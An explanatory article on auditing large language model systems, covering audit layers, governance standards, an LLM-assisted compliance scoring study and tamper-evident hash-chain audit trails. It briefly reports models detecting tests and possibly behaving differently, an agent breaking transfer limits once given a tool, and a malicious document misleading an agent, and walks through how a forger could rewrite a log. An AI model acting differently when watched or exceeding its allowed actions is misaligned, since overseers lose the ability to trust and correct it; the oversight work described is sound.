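# Audit frameworks for large language model systems: logging, technical testing and intervention, and oversight

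## What it means to audit a language model system

An auditor of a large language model system compares evidence about the system with stated criteria, documents the comparison, and reports the result to someone who can act on it. A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use such models to draft notes, answer customers and sort applications. The people affected can seldom inspect the software themselves.

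Auditing is much older than language models, and its vocabulary comes from quality management. ISO 9000:2015, a standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process of obtaining objective evidence and judging from it how far the audit criteria are met. *Audit*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA), uses the same wording. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) include published standards, laws and an organisation's own policies among the possible criteria.

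Without agreed criteria, two competent people can study the same data and reach opposite verdicts. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, recall the dispute over COMPAS, a risk-scoring tool (not a language model) that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued that the tool wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than others. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated across groups, meaning that defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. The two sides disagreed about which standard a fair tool has to meet, and more measurement could not have settled that.

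### The system around the model

A language model system consists of a large language model, its prompts, data sources and tools, the surrounding software, and the people who use its output. Prompts are the written instructions and questions the model receives. Tools are functions it can call, such as a database search or a bank transfer.

Even a plain chatbot has many parts. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical retail bank that wants an assistant to answer mortgage questions. The bank buys a base model and trains it further on old customer-service transcripts and the bank's mortgage policies. Engineers write prompt templates, connect the model to a product catalogue so it can look up current rates and eligibility rules, add filters against inappropriate content, and release the assistant to some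 customers. Months later, a customer follows its advice, and the underwriters say the recommended mortgage does not suit the customer's income and risk profile.

An auditor who tested only the base model might well find nothing wrong with it, because the fault could lie elsewhere in the system. The catalogue could have held an outdated eligibility rule, a template could have led the model to name a product in every reply, or someone could have changed a setting in a hurry without telling anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for judging one component in isolation and applying the result to the whole system.

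Experiments show that the other parts of a system can change its behaviour while the model stays the same. Many systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reports that Llama-3-8B, a small open model, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time with retrieved documents, even when the documents were safe. Researchers are still studying how widely that result applies. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) re-examines cases where safe documents lead to unsafe answers, looking more closely at what "unsafe" should mean for documents and for answers. It also cites earlier work suggesting that some models look safe only because they are poor at extracting and summarising what they retrieve. Tools can also change behaviour. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on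 Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested Llama 3.1, an older open model, in a simulated bank with a $1,000 transfer limit. The model never advised breaking the rules in text, but once it had a transfer tool, it broke them or tried to in up to 85% of cases, depending on how the request was framed.

The evidence on surrounding software is more mixed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both on their own and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that feeds a model its prompts and assembles its answers. Averaged over all models, two of the scaffolds lowered measured safety by less than one percentage point. The third, which splits a task among several calls to the model and merges the replies, lowered it by 7.3 points. On a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, the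 third scaffold made Claude Opus 4.6 score 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 score 18.8 points better. Part of the cause was that the scaffold often dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up the questions. Gringras built the test pipeline mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and asks for an independent replication. The results support testing every configuration separately, since scaffolds do not make models either less safe or safer in general.

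*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents (models that act through tools over several steps), treats safety as a property of a model working in a particular harness and environment. The harness is the software that runs the model as an agent, carries out its tool calls and logs the run. Chat products raise a similar problem, because developers and researchers often test the model through a programming interface that ordinary users never use. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) argues that such a test cannot show whether the product itself answers as accurately, draws on the same sources or applies its safety mechanisms as consistently.

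An audit also has to examine how staff use the system. In a second imagined case from Ojewale and colleagues, a health system installs an assistant that drafts visit summaries and follow-up plans, which clinicians can accept, edit or overwrite. After some months, the patient safety office notices that patients with abnormal test results have waited too long for follow-up. The drafts may have left out recommendations, or clinicians may have come to rely on the default plans. To find out, investigators need to know, among other things, how often clinicians accepted a draft almost unchanged, which they cannot learn by testing the model.

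Both cases are decision-critical settings, meaning uses in which a system's output helps settle something of consequence for a person, such as a job, a loan or a treatment. The output need not be the decision itself. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes the scale of such use in medicine. It summarises research published in *JAMA* in October 2026 on some 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners who used OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinical questions. The platform's monthly active users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and 51.9% of their queries concerned clinical decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026), a blog essay on the study, points out that three of the researchers came from OpenEvidence and that the data cannot show whether the answers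 were right or changed anyone's care. It also notes that clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, which matters for auditing because a wrong answer is presumably hardest to spot in an unfamiliar field. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in some specialties to 88% in emergency medicine.

### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation as any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a model, a system or the organisation that runs it. They distinguish it from verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as a company's figure for the computing power used in training. An audit can draw on both, but it also needs a qualified examiner, a systematic procedure and a conclusion that gives others grounds for confidence.

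If a bank tests its assistant and finds that it answers 94% of the questions correctly, the bank has run an evaluation. The score becomes useful to an audit once someone has decided what score is good enough, on which questions, and who must be told about a shortfall. The auditor also has to check how the score was measured. In Gringras's experiments, a model that scored 90% on a bias benchmark could score 99% on the same questions without the multiple-choice options. Across benchmarks, changing the format typically moved the result by about 5 to 20 percentage points. The two formats also needed different scoring methods, so the gap reflects the measuring procedure and is little evidence of any change in the model.

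Monitoring is the continuous observation of a system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, defines it more broadly as any measurement after release, "potentially 'continuous'", from field studies to incident tracking. The paper argues for monitoring on the grounds that testing before release has limits. Most evaluations before release take place in controlled conditions that leave out the variety of real use, and the same input can produce different outputs. Some models have also detected that they were being tested, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently elsewhere.

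Monitoring and auditing differ partly in timing. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) distinguishes monitoring, which detects violations in real time, from auditing, which mainly compares past behaviour with a prescribed set of properties. Both can use the same log.

Audit findings also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies adjust the model and its software and users change their habits. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding to lapse when those no longer hold. Vadlamani and colleagues go further and treat auditing as continuously estimating, with statistics, the risk that a system in use is breaking a constraint such as fairness or safety. This brings auditing close to monitoring, but the distinction is still worth keeping because a monitor's alarm usually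 goes to the people who run the system, and they may have reasons to ignore it.

### Who audits, and with what access

The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In the clinical example, the vendor of the note-drafting assistant is the provider and the health system is the deployer. The bank is harder to classify because it bought a base model but trained and configured the assistant itself.

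Either of them can audit itself, which is called an internal audit. The ISO definition permits this if the auditor is not responsible for the activity being audited. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent outside body, such as a certification firm or a government agency. ISO also recognises second-party audits, in which a customer or another interested party audits an organisation, as when a hospital inspects its software vendor.

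Internal auditors know the system and can reach almost everything in it, but their employer has a stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues describe AI developers that must judge whether their own product is too risky to release while competing on speed and market position, and safety teams under pressure to narrow their checks or sign off early. Outside testers at British and American government institutes have examined models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. However, independence does not make a bad test reliable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) grants that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but stresses that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure.

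Audits also differ in what they examine. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) distinguishes narrow audits, which examine a system's outputs for different inputs and suit questions of unlawful discrimination, from broad audits, which examine how the organisation governs its development work. Audits are also commonly divided more finely into governance, model and application audits.

What an auditor can conclude depends on access. Black-box access allows an auditor to see only inputs and outputs. White-box access also opens the model's weights (the numbers that training has set) and its internal activity. Grey-box access lies between the two and might include documentation and controlled testing. Vadlamani and colleagues match the usual auditors with the access they tend to get:

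| Auditor | Usual access | Typical work |
|---|---|---|
| Internal teams | White-box | Examine training data and pipelines; run safety evaluations |
| Trusted third-party auditors | Grey-box | Assess documentation and test protocols; test under controlled access |
| Regulators and government agencies | Grey-box or white-box | Check legal requirements; review documentation or logs |
| Outside researchers and civil society | Black-box | Vary the inputs and study the outputs |
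| Users | Black-box | Report failures from everyday use |

The people at the bottom of the table see the least of how the system works inside, but they encounter failures that may never occur in a controlled test. Even full technical access leaves some questions unanswered. An auditor could have every weight of the bank's model and still not know who approved its release. Finding that out takes governance records and interviews with staff, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to both.

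### Three sources of evidence

Evidence for an audit comes from records, from tests and interventions, and from checks on oversight. Records show what happened and who approved it. The most complete kind is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of technical events and human decisions. Tests and interventions show what the system does when someone changes something, such as a name on an application, a document in the search results or, with white-box access, the activity inside the model. Oversight checks show whether anyone would notice a fault and act on it. Methods for checking oversight are immature. Vadlamani and colleagues find no good benchmarks for how people understand, trust and respond to a system's recommendations, and say it is unclear where an evaluation should begin.

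A hypothetical case shows why an auditor needs all of them. A self-employed baker applies to a bank for a loan to replace an oven. The bank's language model system reads her accounts, retrieves the lending policy and recommends refusing the loan, citing irregular income. A loan officer confirms the refusal, and the baker complains.

The bank's records show which model version and prompt ran that morning, and which edition of the lending policy the system retrieved. They also show that the head of retail lending had approved the prompt three weeks earlier, and that the officer confirmed the refusal 50 seconds after the recommendation appeared. Every entry is accurate, but the refusal may still be unfair. The records cannot show how the system would have treated a salaried applicant with the same finances, because no such person applied.

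So an auditor makes up 300 pairs of applications that differ only in the source of income and submits them to the system. In 41 pairs, it recommends a loan for the salaried applicant and refusal for the self-employed one. It never does the reverse. The bank's own policy forbids treating self-employment as a mark against an applicant, so the system fails to meet the bank's criterion. But the test does not show who let the faulty prompt through, or whether the version tested is the one that assessed the baker. It also covers only the system's recommendations, and a careful loan officer might have overruled all 41.

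To test whether the officers would correct the system's errors, the auditor places 50 recommendations with known errors in their ordinary queue. They overturn six. The officers have the authority to overrule the system, but they also have a target of 60 files an hour. Even if they had caught all 50 errors, the system's recommendations would still have been biased against the self-employed. Their poor result also does not establish that the baker should have had her loan, because someone would need to read her accounts to determine that.

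## Auditing the organisation, the model and the application

The bank in that example could examine its own prompts, records and staff. A hospital that buys an assistant for writing clinical notes has a harder task, because a fault in a patient's notes may have started with the hospital, the software vendor or the company that supplied the vendor's language model. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) divides auditing into three layers. Governance audits examine the company that develops the model, model audits examine the model before release, and application audits examine the products that others build on it.

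| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company that develops the model | The model and its training data | A product built on the model |
| Criteria | Good practice in development and risk management; complete documentation | Performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness, among others | Laws, sector standards and ethical principles; the model's intended uses; effects on people |
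| Timing | Before others adapt the model | After initial training, before release | Before deployment and continuously afterwards |
| Access | Documents, staff, premises and training data | The model's parameters and training data | Usually inputs and outputs only |
| Output | Full report to management; extracts for regulators and product developers | Report on capabilities and limitations | Published findings, at least in summary; logs of outputs and their effects |

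Under the framework, independent outside auditors would assess every layer. They need not come from the same firm, since assessing a company's management takes different skills from testing a neural network. Governance and model audits would be compulsory for every company that develops and distributes language models, while application audits would be more selective. The framework is a design based on a review of 126 documents and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers, not on a trial.

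### Why earlier procedures did not fit

Earlier AI audits mostly concerned systems with a single purpose, such as screening job applicants or reading medical scans. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) describes an internal audit in which a dedicated team of employees examines a product before launch. One of its examples is an imagined photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. In the scoping stage, the auditors review the intended use and the company's ethical principles, and ask who might be harmed. In the mapping stage, they identify the people involved, interview engineers and start listing the ways the product could fail. The booth might exclude autistic customers, or people from cultures where it is not usual to smile for photographs. In the artefact collection stage, they gather documents on the data, the model and the design, and may require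 the product team to write any that are missing. The last two stages are testing, which concentrates on the highest-ranked risks, and reflection. The findings can lead the company to abandon the product.

This procedure suits a company that knows what its product is for. The developer of a language model knows much less, because other companies will adapt the model to uses the developer never considered. The model may also show abilities that nobody predicted, and some models keep learning after release. Mökander and colleagues use these differences to derive seven claims about how to audit language models.

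"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" argues that auditors must ask open-ended questions about risk as well as check compliance with fixed rules, because standards were still unsettled in 2023 and the same model may serve many sectors with different rules. It also argues that audits must cover both the organisation and the technology, and that technical methods need substantial revision because they assumed a system with a defined function. The paper gives model audits a special role, because a developer that cannot foresee every use can still document the model's limitations for those who will build on it. It also calls for some continuous auditing after release.

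The remaining two claims are that audits must be external, to avoid the conflicts of interest of internal ones, and that they require the company's active collaboration, because outsiders lack its access and expertise. These requirements are in tension, and the authors acknowledge reasonable doubts about how independent such an audit can be.

### What auditors do at each layer

In a governance audit, the auditors judge whether the developer's quality management would catch the risks specific to language models. They map who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable if something fails. They also assemble an audit trail of the model's development, covering its purpose, design choices, training data and tests. This trail is separate from the event logs of the deployed system. The developer's directors receive the full report and decide how to respond. Companies usually keep these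 reports private, so the extracts for regulators and product developers are important.

Model auditors have to test a model that does not yet have a definite use. They can examine features that do not depend on its use, such as the completeness of the training data, or try the model on many plausible tasks and combine the results. Mökander and colleagues think the second approach is more promising. They suggest testing for characteristics that relate to a social or ethical risk, carry over to products built on the model, and can be measured with existing tools. Their examples are performance across tasks, robustness against unusual or hostile inputs, information security (how hard it is to extract training data from the model) and truthfulness.

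The need for measurability excludes a good deal from model audits. What counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and the jurisdiction, so the authors leave most of it to application audits. Truthfulness is also hard to measure. TruthfulQA, a benchmark they discuss, gives a percentage score based on 817 questions in 38 fields, including health care. They warn that even a strong score does not show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, which is what a hospital would want to know.

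An application audit has two parts. In the functionality audit, the auditors check whether the product's purpose is lawful and ethical, and whether it fits the intended uses and known limitations of the underlying model. An unlawful product fails this audit even if the model performs well. In the impact audit, they study the product's effects on users, different groups and the environment, regardless of its purpose or design. Before release, they can test the product in a sandbox that imitates the real setting, or reason through plausible scenarios. After release, they need ongoing checks, such as software that raises an alarm when outputs leave an agreed range.

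### From one audit to the next

The paper stresses that the layers work only in combination, with the output of one audit used as input to another. Invented findings about the hospital's note-writing assistant can illustrate this.

The governance auditors find that the model's licence permits drafting notes for a clinician to check but forbids proposing diagnoses. They put this in the extract for product developers. The model auditors find that the model sometimes drops a negative when summarising long documents, so that "no chest pain" becomes "chest pain". They describe the fault in their report on limitations.

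The auditor of the note-writing product receives both documents. She sees from the licence terms that the vendor's newest feature, a list of likely diagnoses, is outside the permitted uses. She also knows to test long consultations because of the report on limitations. The vendor has tried to solve the problem by splitting long consultations into short parts, so she runs 200 long consultations through the product and compares the notes with the transcripts. Two notes still contain the error, and she reports them.

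The vendor removes the diagnosis feature, corrects the remaining fault and sells the product to the hospital. Four months later, monitoring shows that notes from consultations held through an interpreter often omit the follow-up appointment. None of the auditors had tested for that. The vendor removes the patients' identities from the logs and sends the logs to the model's developer, which adds the fault to the model's documentation and works on a correction. At the next governance audit, the auditors check whether the developer has a regular procedure for receiving and acting on such reports.

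All this depends on companies passing on what they know. Mökander and colleagues leave open who should carry out the audits and how to ensure that anyone acts on the findings. They also decide against governance audits for companies that build products on language models, because they consider such companies too numerous. So nobody would audit the vendor's management as a whole, although the vendor decides whether to report the interpreter problem to the model's developer. The application auditor would partly fill this gap by checking that the vendor has plans for monitoring and for reporting failures. An update to the model could also make the report on limitations out of date.

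### Conceded limits and the 2024 extension

The paper acknowledges that its model audits need valid measures, which are hard to find. Robustness and truthfulness are contested concepts, and once a measure becomes a target, companies may learn to score well on it without improving anything else. There is also a lack of institutions to do the auditing. The paper considers several candidates, including private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, non-profit organisations and international organisations, but does not choose between them. Private firms have reason to keep up with a fast-moving field, but they depend on good relations with the companies that pay them. A government agency could be more uniform and independent, but with longer delays.

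Audits also cannot address some harms. If a model translates well enough to put translators out of work, it is not malfunctioning, and the authors regard the distribution of gains and losses as a matter for political reform. They add that governance audits make most sense while only a few organisations can train and distribute large models. Freely available models weaken that assumption.

In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extend the three layers to systems that produce images, audio and code as well as text. They keep the structure, but their examples of what model auditors should test no longer include truthfulness, only performance, information security and robustness. Information security is easy to extend to these systems, since researchers had already recovered training images from image generators. They also concede that any fixed procedure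 quickly becomes outdated as systems become more autonomous and adaptable. It is hard to predict how a system will fail when it acts on its own in a changing environment, and today's agents make that concern more pressing than it was in 2024.

### Governance audits against published standards

Governance auditors now have two main sources of criteria. The first is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023. It groups its guidance under four functions. Govern covers responsibilities and the organisation's approach to risk, Map covers the context in which risks arise, Measure covers how they are assessed, and Manage covers the response to them. The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations against it. The second is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published in December 2023. It sets requirements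 for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and procedures by which an organisation directs its work with AI. The standard includes controls on data, the life cycle of AI systems and relations with suppliers, and an outside body can certify that an organisation meets it.

An auditor has to turn such general requirements into requests for evidence. For a control on suppliers, she might ask the note-writing vendor for its contract with the model's developer, and for proof that someone read the report on limitations before the last update. She would then interview that person. *AI Security Compliance and Risk Assessment Framework for Large Language Model Systems*, a master's thesis at the University of Washington (Bhaladhare, 2026), argues that neither of the documents that set these requirements contains controls specific enough to test a particular language model system. Auditors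 have to supply the detail by expert judgement, and their judgements may differ.

A further standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. It builds on the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, and IEC (2025) says it aims to show that certifiers are competent, consistent and reliable. The requirements cover conflicts of interest, the technical competence of staff and, in a binding annex, the time an audit should take. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025), the British edition, links the specific competence criteria to the newness of this certification market. Certifiers also have duties after the first audit, including surveillance and recertification, and the standard covers suspending a certificate, withdrawing it or narrowing its scope. The standard supplies some of the institutional backing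 that Mökander and colleagues found missing, though only for certifying management systems.

### Turning standards into testable controls

Bhaladhare tried to supply the missing detail with 30 controls, five in each of six areas, including governance, data and monitoring. The controls are concrete. To check that responsibilities are clear, for example, the auditor asks who owns the model and requests the document that defines that person's authority. Scores run from 0 to 5. A spoken or written assurance without documents earns 1, a formal policy in consistent use earns 3, and a 5 requires automated monitoring and evidence of improvement over several periods.

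To check for gaps, Bhaladhare compared the standards with a list of ten security risks for language model applications from OWASP, a software security community. Three of the risks had no dedicated entry in NIST's framework: leaks of the system's hidden instructions, weaknesses in the databases used for retrieval, and uncontrolled use of computing resources. She built a control for each by combining existing entries. NIST had published a supplement on generative AI in July 2024.

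Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, read the evidence for each control and proposed a score, which a human operator could change. Bhaladhare tested this tool on three invented organisations, using documents written to represent weak, moderate and strong governance. Two human assessors scored the same 90 controls without seeing the tool's scores.

| Invented system | Intended standard | Reported overall score | Tool's average out of 5 | Assessors' average out of 5 |
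|---|---|---|---|---|
| AskHR, a staff-policy chatbot | Low and uneven | 23% | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| HelpdeskAI, an internal assistant | Moderate | 33% | 2.20 | 2.17 |
| FinSight, a bank's advisory tool | High | 71% | 4.03 | 3.90 |

The tool ranked the three organisations as intended, but the thesis's figures are inconsistent. An average of 2.20 out of 5 is 44%, not 33%, and the other two averages correspond to 16% and 81%. With either set of percentages, the ranking is the same and the results fall within the target ranges that Bhaladhare had set in advance. The inconsistency is a more serious problem for the comparison with the human assessors. The thesis's discussion of FinSight gives three controls a score of 1 because the evidence was inadequate, but the scores it compares with the assessors' include none below 4.

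Bhaladhare reports that the tool agreed with the assessors on 81.1% of controls, and that the assessors agreed with each other on 72.2%. The first figure is higher partly because it uses a looser measure. It counts any score within half a point of the assessors' average as agreement, so when one assessor gave 2 and the other 3, either score from the tool counted. The assessors also knew Bhaladhare personally and had seen the score ranges she expected.

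For two of AskHR's controls, on privacy and on testing against attacks, the only evidence was an assurance without supporting documents. The tool gave each control a 1, as the scale prescribes, but both assessors gave each a 3 because they found the description specific and plausible. Bhaladhare treats this as a sign that the tool is too strict, but it could equally mean that the assessors departed from the criteria. This disagreement is more informative than the totals because it shows that detailed controls evidently did not remove the auditors' discretion.

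### What a certificate can show about a model

The tool scored documents and never tested a chatbot. A company could earn a 4 for testing its system against attacks by showing that it ran the tests regularly and tracked the results, even if many attacks still succeeded. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 has the same limitation. A hospital might learn from it that the vendor has a sound procedure for handling errors, but not how often the assistant drops a negative from a patient's notes.

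Mökander and colleagues largely accept the point. They say that governance audits can directly reduce some risks, such as malicious use and leaks of sensitive training data, but affect most others only indirectly. In their scheme, the model and application audits examine how the model behaves. This is a good answer for someone who has the results of all three audits, but little help to a hospital that has only the vendor's certificate, which may not even cover the product in question. A certificate is also either granted or refused, whereas the AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI developers grade how much confidence an audit justifies.

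Some evidence suggests that an organisation's management affects how its products behave. Mökander and colleagues cite a study of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The software was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved it after the study was published. They infer that the main problem had been inadequate risk management, since the companies evidently could have fixed the software earlier. This inference is plausible and gives a reason to audit the organisation. But outsiders exposed the errors by testing the products, and the episode does not show that a review of the companies' procedures would have found them sooner.

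## Audit trails for language model systems

Governance auditors depend on an organisation's written records. If nobody recorded who approved the hospital's note-writing assistant, or which prompt it was running in March, an auditor has to reconstruct the answer from emails and memories. Ojewale and colleagues write that in many current deployments such facts are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files, vendor documents and email threads. They propose that organisations record these facts as they arise, in a single audit trail that covers a model from its training data to its daily use. They apply the idea to their two imagined cases, the bank's mortgage assistant and the clinical assistant.

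Existing documents and tools cover parts of this history. Model cards, the summaries that developers publish with a model, describe it at one point in time. Engineers' tracking software records code, data and settings in detail, but often omits who approved a change and why. The proposed trail puts technical records and records of human decisions in one chronological sequence.

### From training data to daily use

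The framework follows a model through five stages:

| Stage | Technical record | Decisions and responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources and licences of the data; filtering; training settings; evaluations that justified release | Permission to start a large training run; exceptions for particular data sources; release terms |
| Model selection | Exact model and version; how the organisation obtained it | Intended and excluded uses; who owns the project and who authorised it |
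| Adaptation and evaluation | Data for further training; versions of prompts, search indexes, tools and filters; test results and their scope | Decision that the system is ready, with any conditions or waivers |
| Deployment | Version in use, where and since when; prompts, settings and filters in force | Decision to go live; limits such as a pilot group; who may change the system or roll it back |
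| Operation | Amount of use; recurring checks; incidents; updates | Who handled an incident, on what evidence, and what they decided; approval of each update |

No single organisation fills in every row. The bank buys its base model, so its trail starts with model selection. Ojewale and colleagues treat that choice as a governance decision, because the bank inherits the model's limitations and contract terms, and the provider may change the model later. If the team does not yet know which customers will use the assistant, the trail gets a separate entry once the application and its users are decided.

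Adaptation includes changes to prompts, retrieved documents and filters, which shape the assistant's behaviour without any training. The framework requires a version number for each of these, so that every change can be traced to a date and a named person. For deployment, the framework calls for enough detail for an auditor to judge whether a change in configuration could explain a change in outcomes, but not for every low-level setting.

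### Approvals, waivers and attestations

The trail records human decisions as three kinds of event. An approval gives permission, for example to use a dataset or to offer a new version to more customers. A risk waiver allows a departure from a standard control for a limited time or purpose. In an attestation, someone vouches for a fact, such as that the licence covers the training data. Each entry names the person responsible and the model, dataset or deployment concerned, gives the reasons, and cites supporting documents such as a risk assessment.

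Suppose the bank requires a fairness test before any release, and a risk manager waives it for a two-week pilot. If the waiver is in an email folder and the release is in an engineering log, neither record looks odd by itself. If a single audit trail lists both in order, an auditor can see that the pilot was still running in week six without the test.

### Capturing, storing and using events

The architecture has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters report events from the tools that staff already use. An emitter in the training software reports the start of a run and its settings and scores. Other emitters report new versions, changed prompts, triggered filters and incidents. People enter their own decisions. In llm-audit-trail, the Python library that accompanies the paper, a command-line program prompts the approver for a reason and a scope, and a settings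 file determines which answers are required.

All events share the same core fields. These give the event's identifier, timestamp and type, and the system and actor that produced it. Three more identifiers link it to a model, a dataset and a deployment. A free-form field holds the details, two fields hold fingerprints that protect the record against later edits, and a signature is optional. Particular sectors can add rules. For example, a profile for high-risk uses might require an approval before any completed deployment, or a regular check for changes in the system's behaviour.

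The store layer keeps events in a log that software can add to but should never edit. The log could be a database with write-once rules, a plain file or, where several companies are involved, a ledger run by a neutral party. In the use layer, auditors verify the log, filter it by identifier to reconstruct a timeline, compare two releases, and export extracts. Each export can also be logged as an event, to record who inspected the evidence.

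*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) offers some evidence that consistent log fields help investigators. The researchers built a logging system for agents and simulated an incident in which a malicious document misled an agent. A text search of an ordinary log for the relevant safety check returned 79 entries, only one of them correct, while a query on the structured fields returned only the correct entry. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because the researchers wrote both the incident and the queries, and compared their system with a plain log rather than a mature auditing product.

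### A hash chain worked by hand

Keeping events in order does not stop anyone from editing them later, so the framework links them in a hash chain. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. The library uses SHA-256, a public standard whose fingerprints are usually written as 64 characters. The same data always produce the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct different data that match a given fingerprint. The rule for the chain is:

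fingerprint of an event = SHA-256(the event + the previous event's fingerprint)

The first event has no predecessor, so the library uses the fixed word "GENESIS" instead. Here are three events from the mortgage assistant's history, with invented details and invented fingerprints of only four characters:

| Event | Content | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evaluation | Version 3 answers 94% of test questions correctly | GENESIS | 5b0e |
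| 2. Approval | Head of retail lending approves version 3 for general questions only | 5b0e | c417 |
| 3. Prompt change | New template makes version 3 recommend a mortgage in every reply | c417 | 92fa |

The prompt change went beyond the approval. After a customer complains, someone at the bank tries to hide this by editing event 2 to read "for general questions and product recommendations".

An auditor now runs the verification program, which recalculates the chain from the beginning. For event 1, the program gets 5b0e, which matches the stored fingerprint. For event 2, it combines the altered text with 5b0e and gets 0d6b. The stored fingerprint is c417, so verification fails at event 2.

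A more careful forger would also correct the fingerprints:

| The forger changes | The verification program finds |
|---|---|
| The text of event 2 | Event 2 should have the fingerprint 0d6b but has c417 |
| Also event 2's own fingerprint | Event 3 gives c417 as the previous fingerprint, but event 2 now has 0d6b |
| Also the previous fingerprint in event 3 | Event 3 should have the fingerprint e83c but has 92fa |
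| Also event 3's own fingerprint | No error |

### When someone rewrites the whole chain

After the fourth change, the false history is as consistent as the true one. In a real log, the forger would have to recalculate the fingerprint of every later event, but SHA-256 involves no secret and the work is quick. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a logging library that builds on the framework of Ojewale and colleagues. The library verified 100,000 events in 1.21 seconds by recalculating every fingerprint, and a forger could rewrite a log of that size in a similar time. In a test, the library caught all 2,000 random edits, deletions, insertions and reorderings, but none of the simulated forgers repaired the chain afterwards. Nakrani acknowledges that someone who controls the storage and recalculates everything would escape detection.

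Removing the latest event is easier still, because no later event refers to it. Ojewale and colleagues write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated it, but this holds only if the auditor knows from another source how the chain should end. When Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions, a plain hash chain exposed edits and deletions at every position except the end of the log. They also produced ten internally consistent alternative histories. Checking the chain alone exposed none of these, but comparing them with fingerprints published elsewhere exposed all ten.

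Signatures are one defence against altered records, because producing one requires a private key. If the head of retail lending signs her approvals with a key that only she holds, an engineer who alters an approval cannot sign the new version. Signatures protect customers less well against a dishonest bank than they protect the bank against a dishonest employee, because the bank may control all the keys. Anyone who steals a key can also sign false entries. Long before language models, Schneier and Kelsey described a method that takes little computation and protects the entries written before an attacker takes over the logging machine. Entries written after that still cannot be trusted.

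The other defence is to place a fingerprint outside the bank's control. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, 2001) describes a trusted third party, called a time stamp authority, that provides evidence that data existed before a particular time. Each night, the bank could send its latest fingerprint, here 92fa, to such an authority without revealing the events behind it. The forged chain ends in e83c, which does not match. The forger could obtain a new timestamp for e83c, but it would be dated after the complaint.

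This works only if the auditor has the original timestamp or knows that the bank should have one for every night. Events since the last timestamp are also unprotected. A bank that planned ahead could keep two versions of its log and get timestamps for both, so it is safer if an outsider receives and keeps each fingerprint. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach), auditors repeatedly challenge the keeper of a log to prove that the log is consistent with what they saw before. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) likewise concludes that a signed chain may pass every check and still have been rewritten, unless another party holds a checkpoint.

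Bindschaedler and colleagues publish a fingerprint on a public blockchain after every 100 events, at a projected cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events on a low-cost network. They recommend this for disputes between organisations that never agreed on an intermediary. They think a timestamp authority may be cheaper and simpler when the parties have already chosen an auditor, as is probably the case for a bank answering to its supervisor. Ojewale and colleagues offer both signatures and outside timestamps as options for stronger deployments, but their library's log relies on the hash chain alone. Fingerprints don't help if an entry was false or missing from the start.

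### What the bank and the health system could learn

With an intact trail, the bank's investigators could find out which version of the assistant the customer used, which prompt and settings were active, and whether the customer was in a group meant to have access. They could also see who had authorised the release, on what conditions, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In the worked example, they would find that the new prompt broke those conditions.

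They still would not know why this customer received unsuitable advice, because the new prompt is only one possible cause. Ojewale and colleagues accept that the bank would have to analyse more logs and interview staff.

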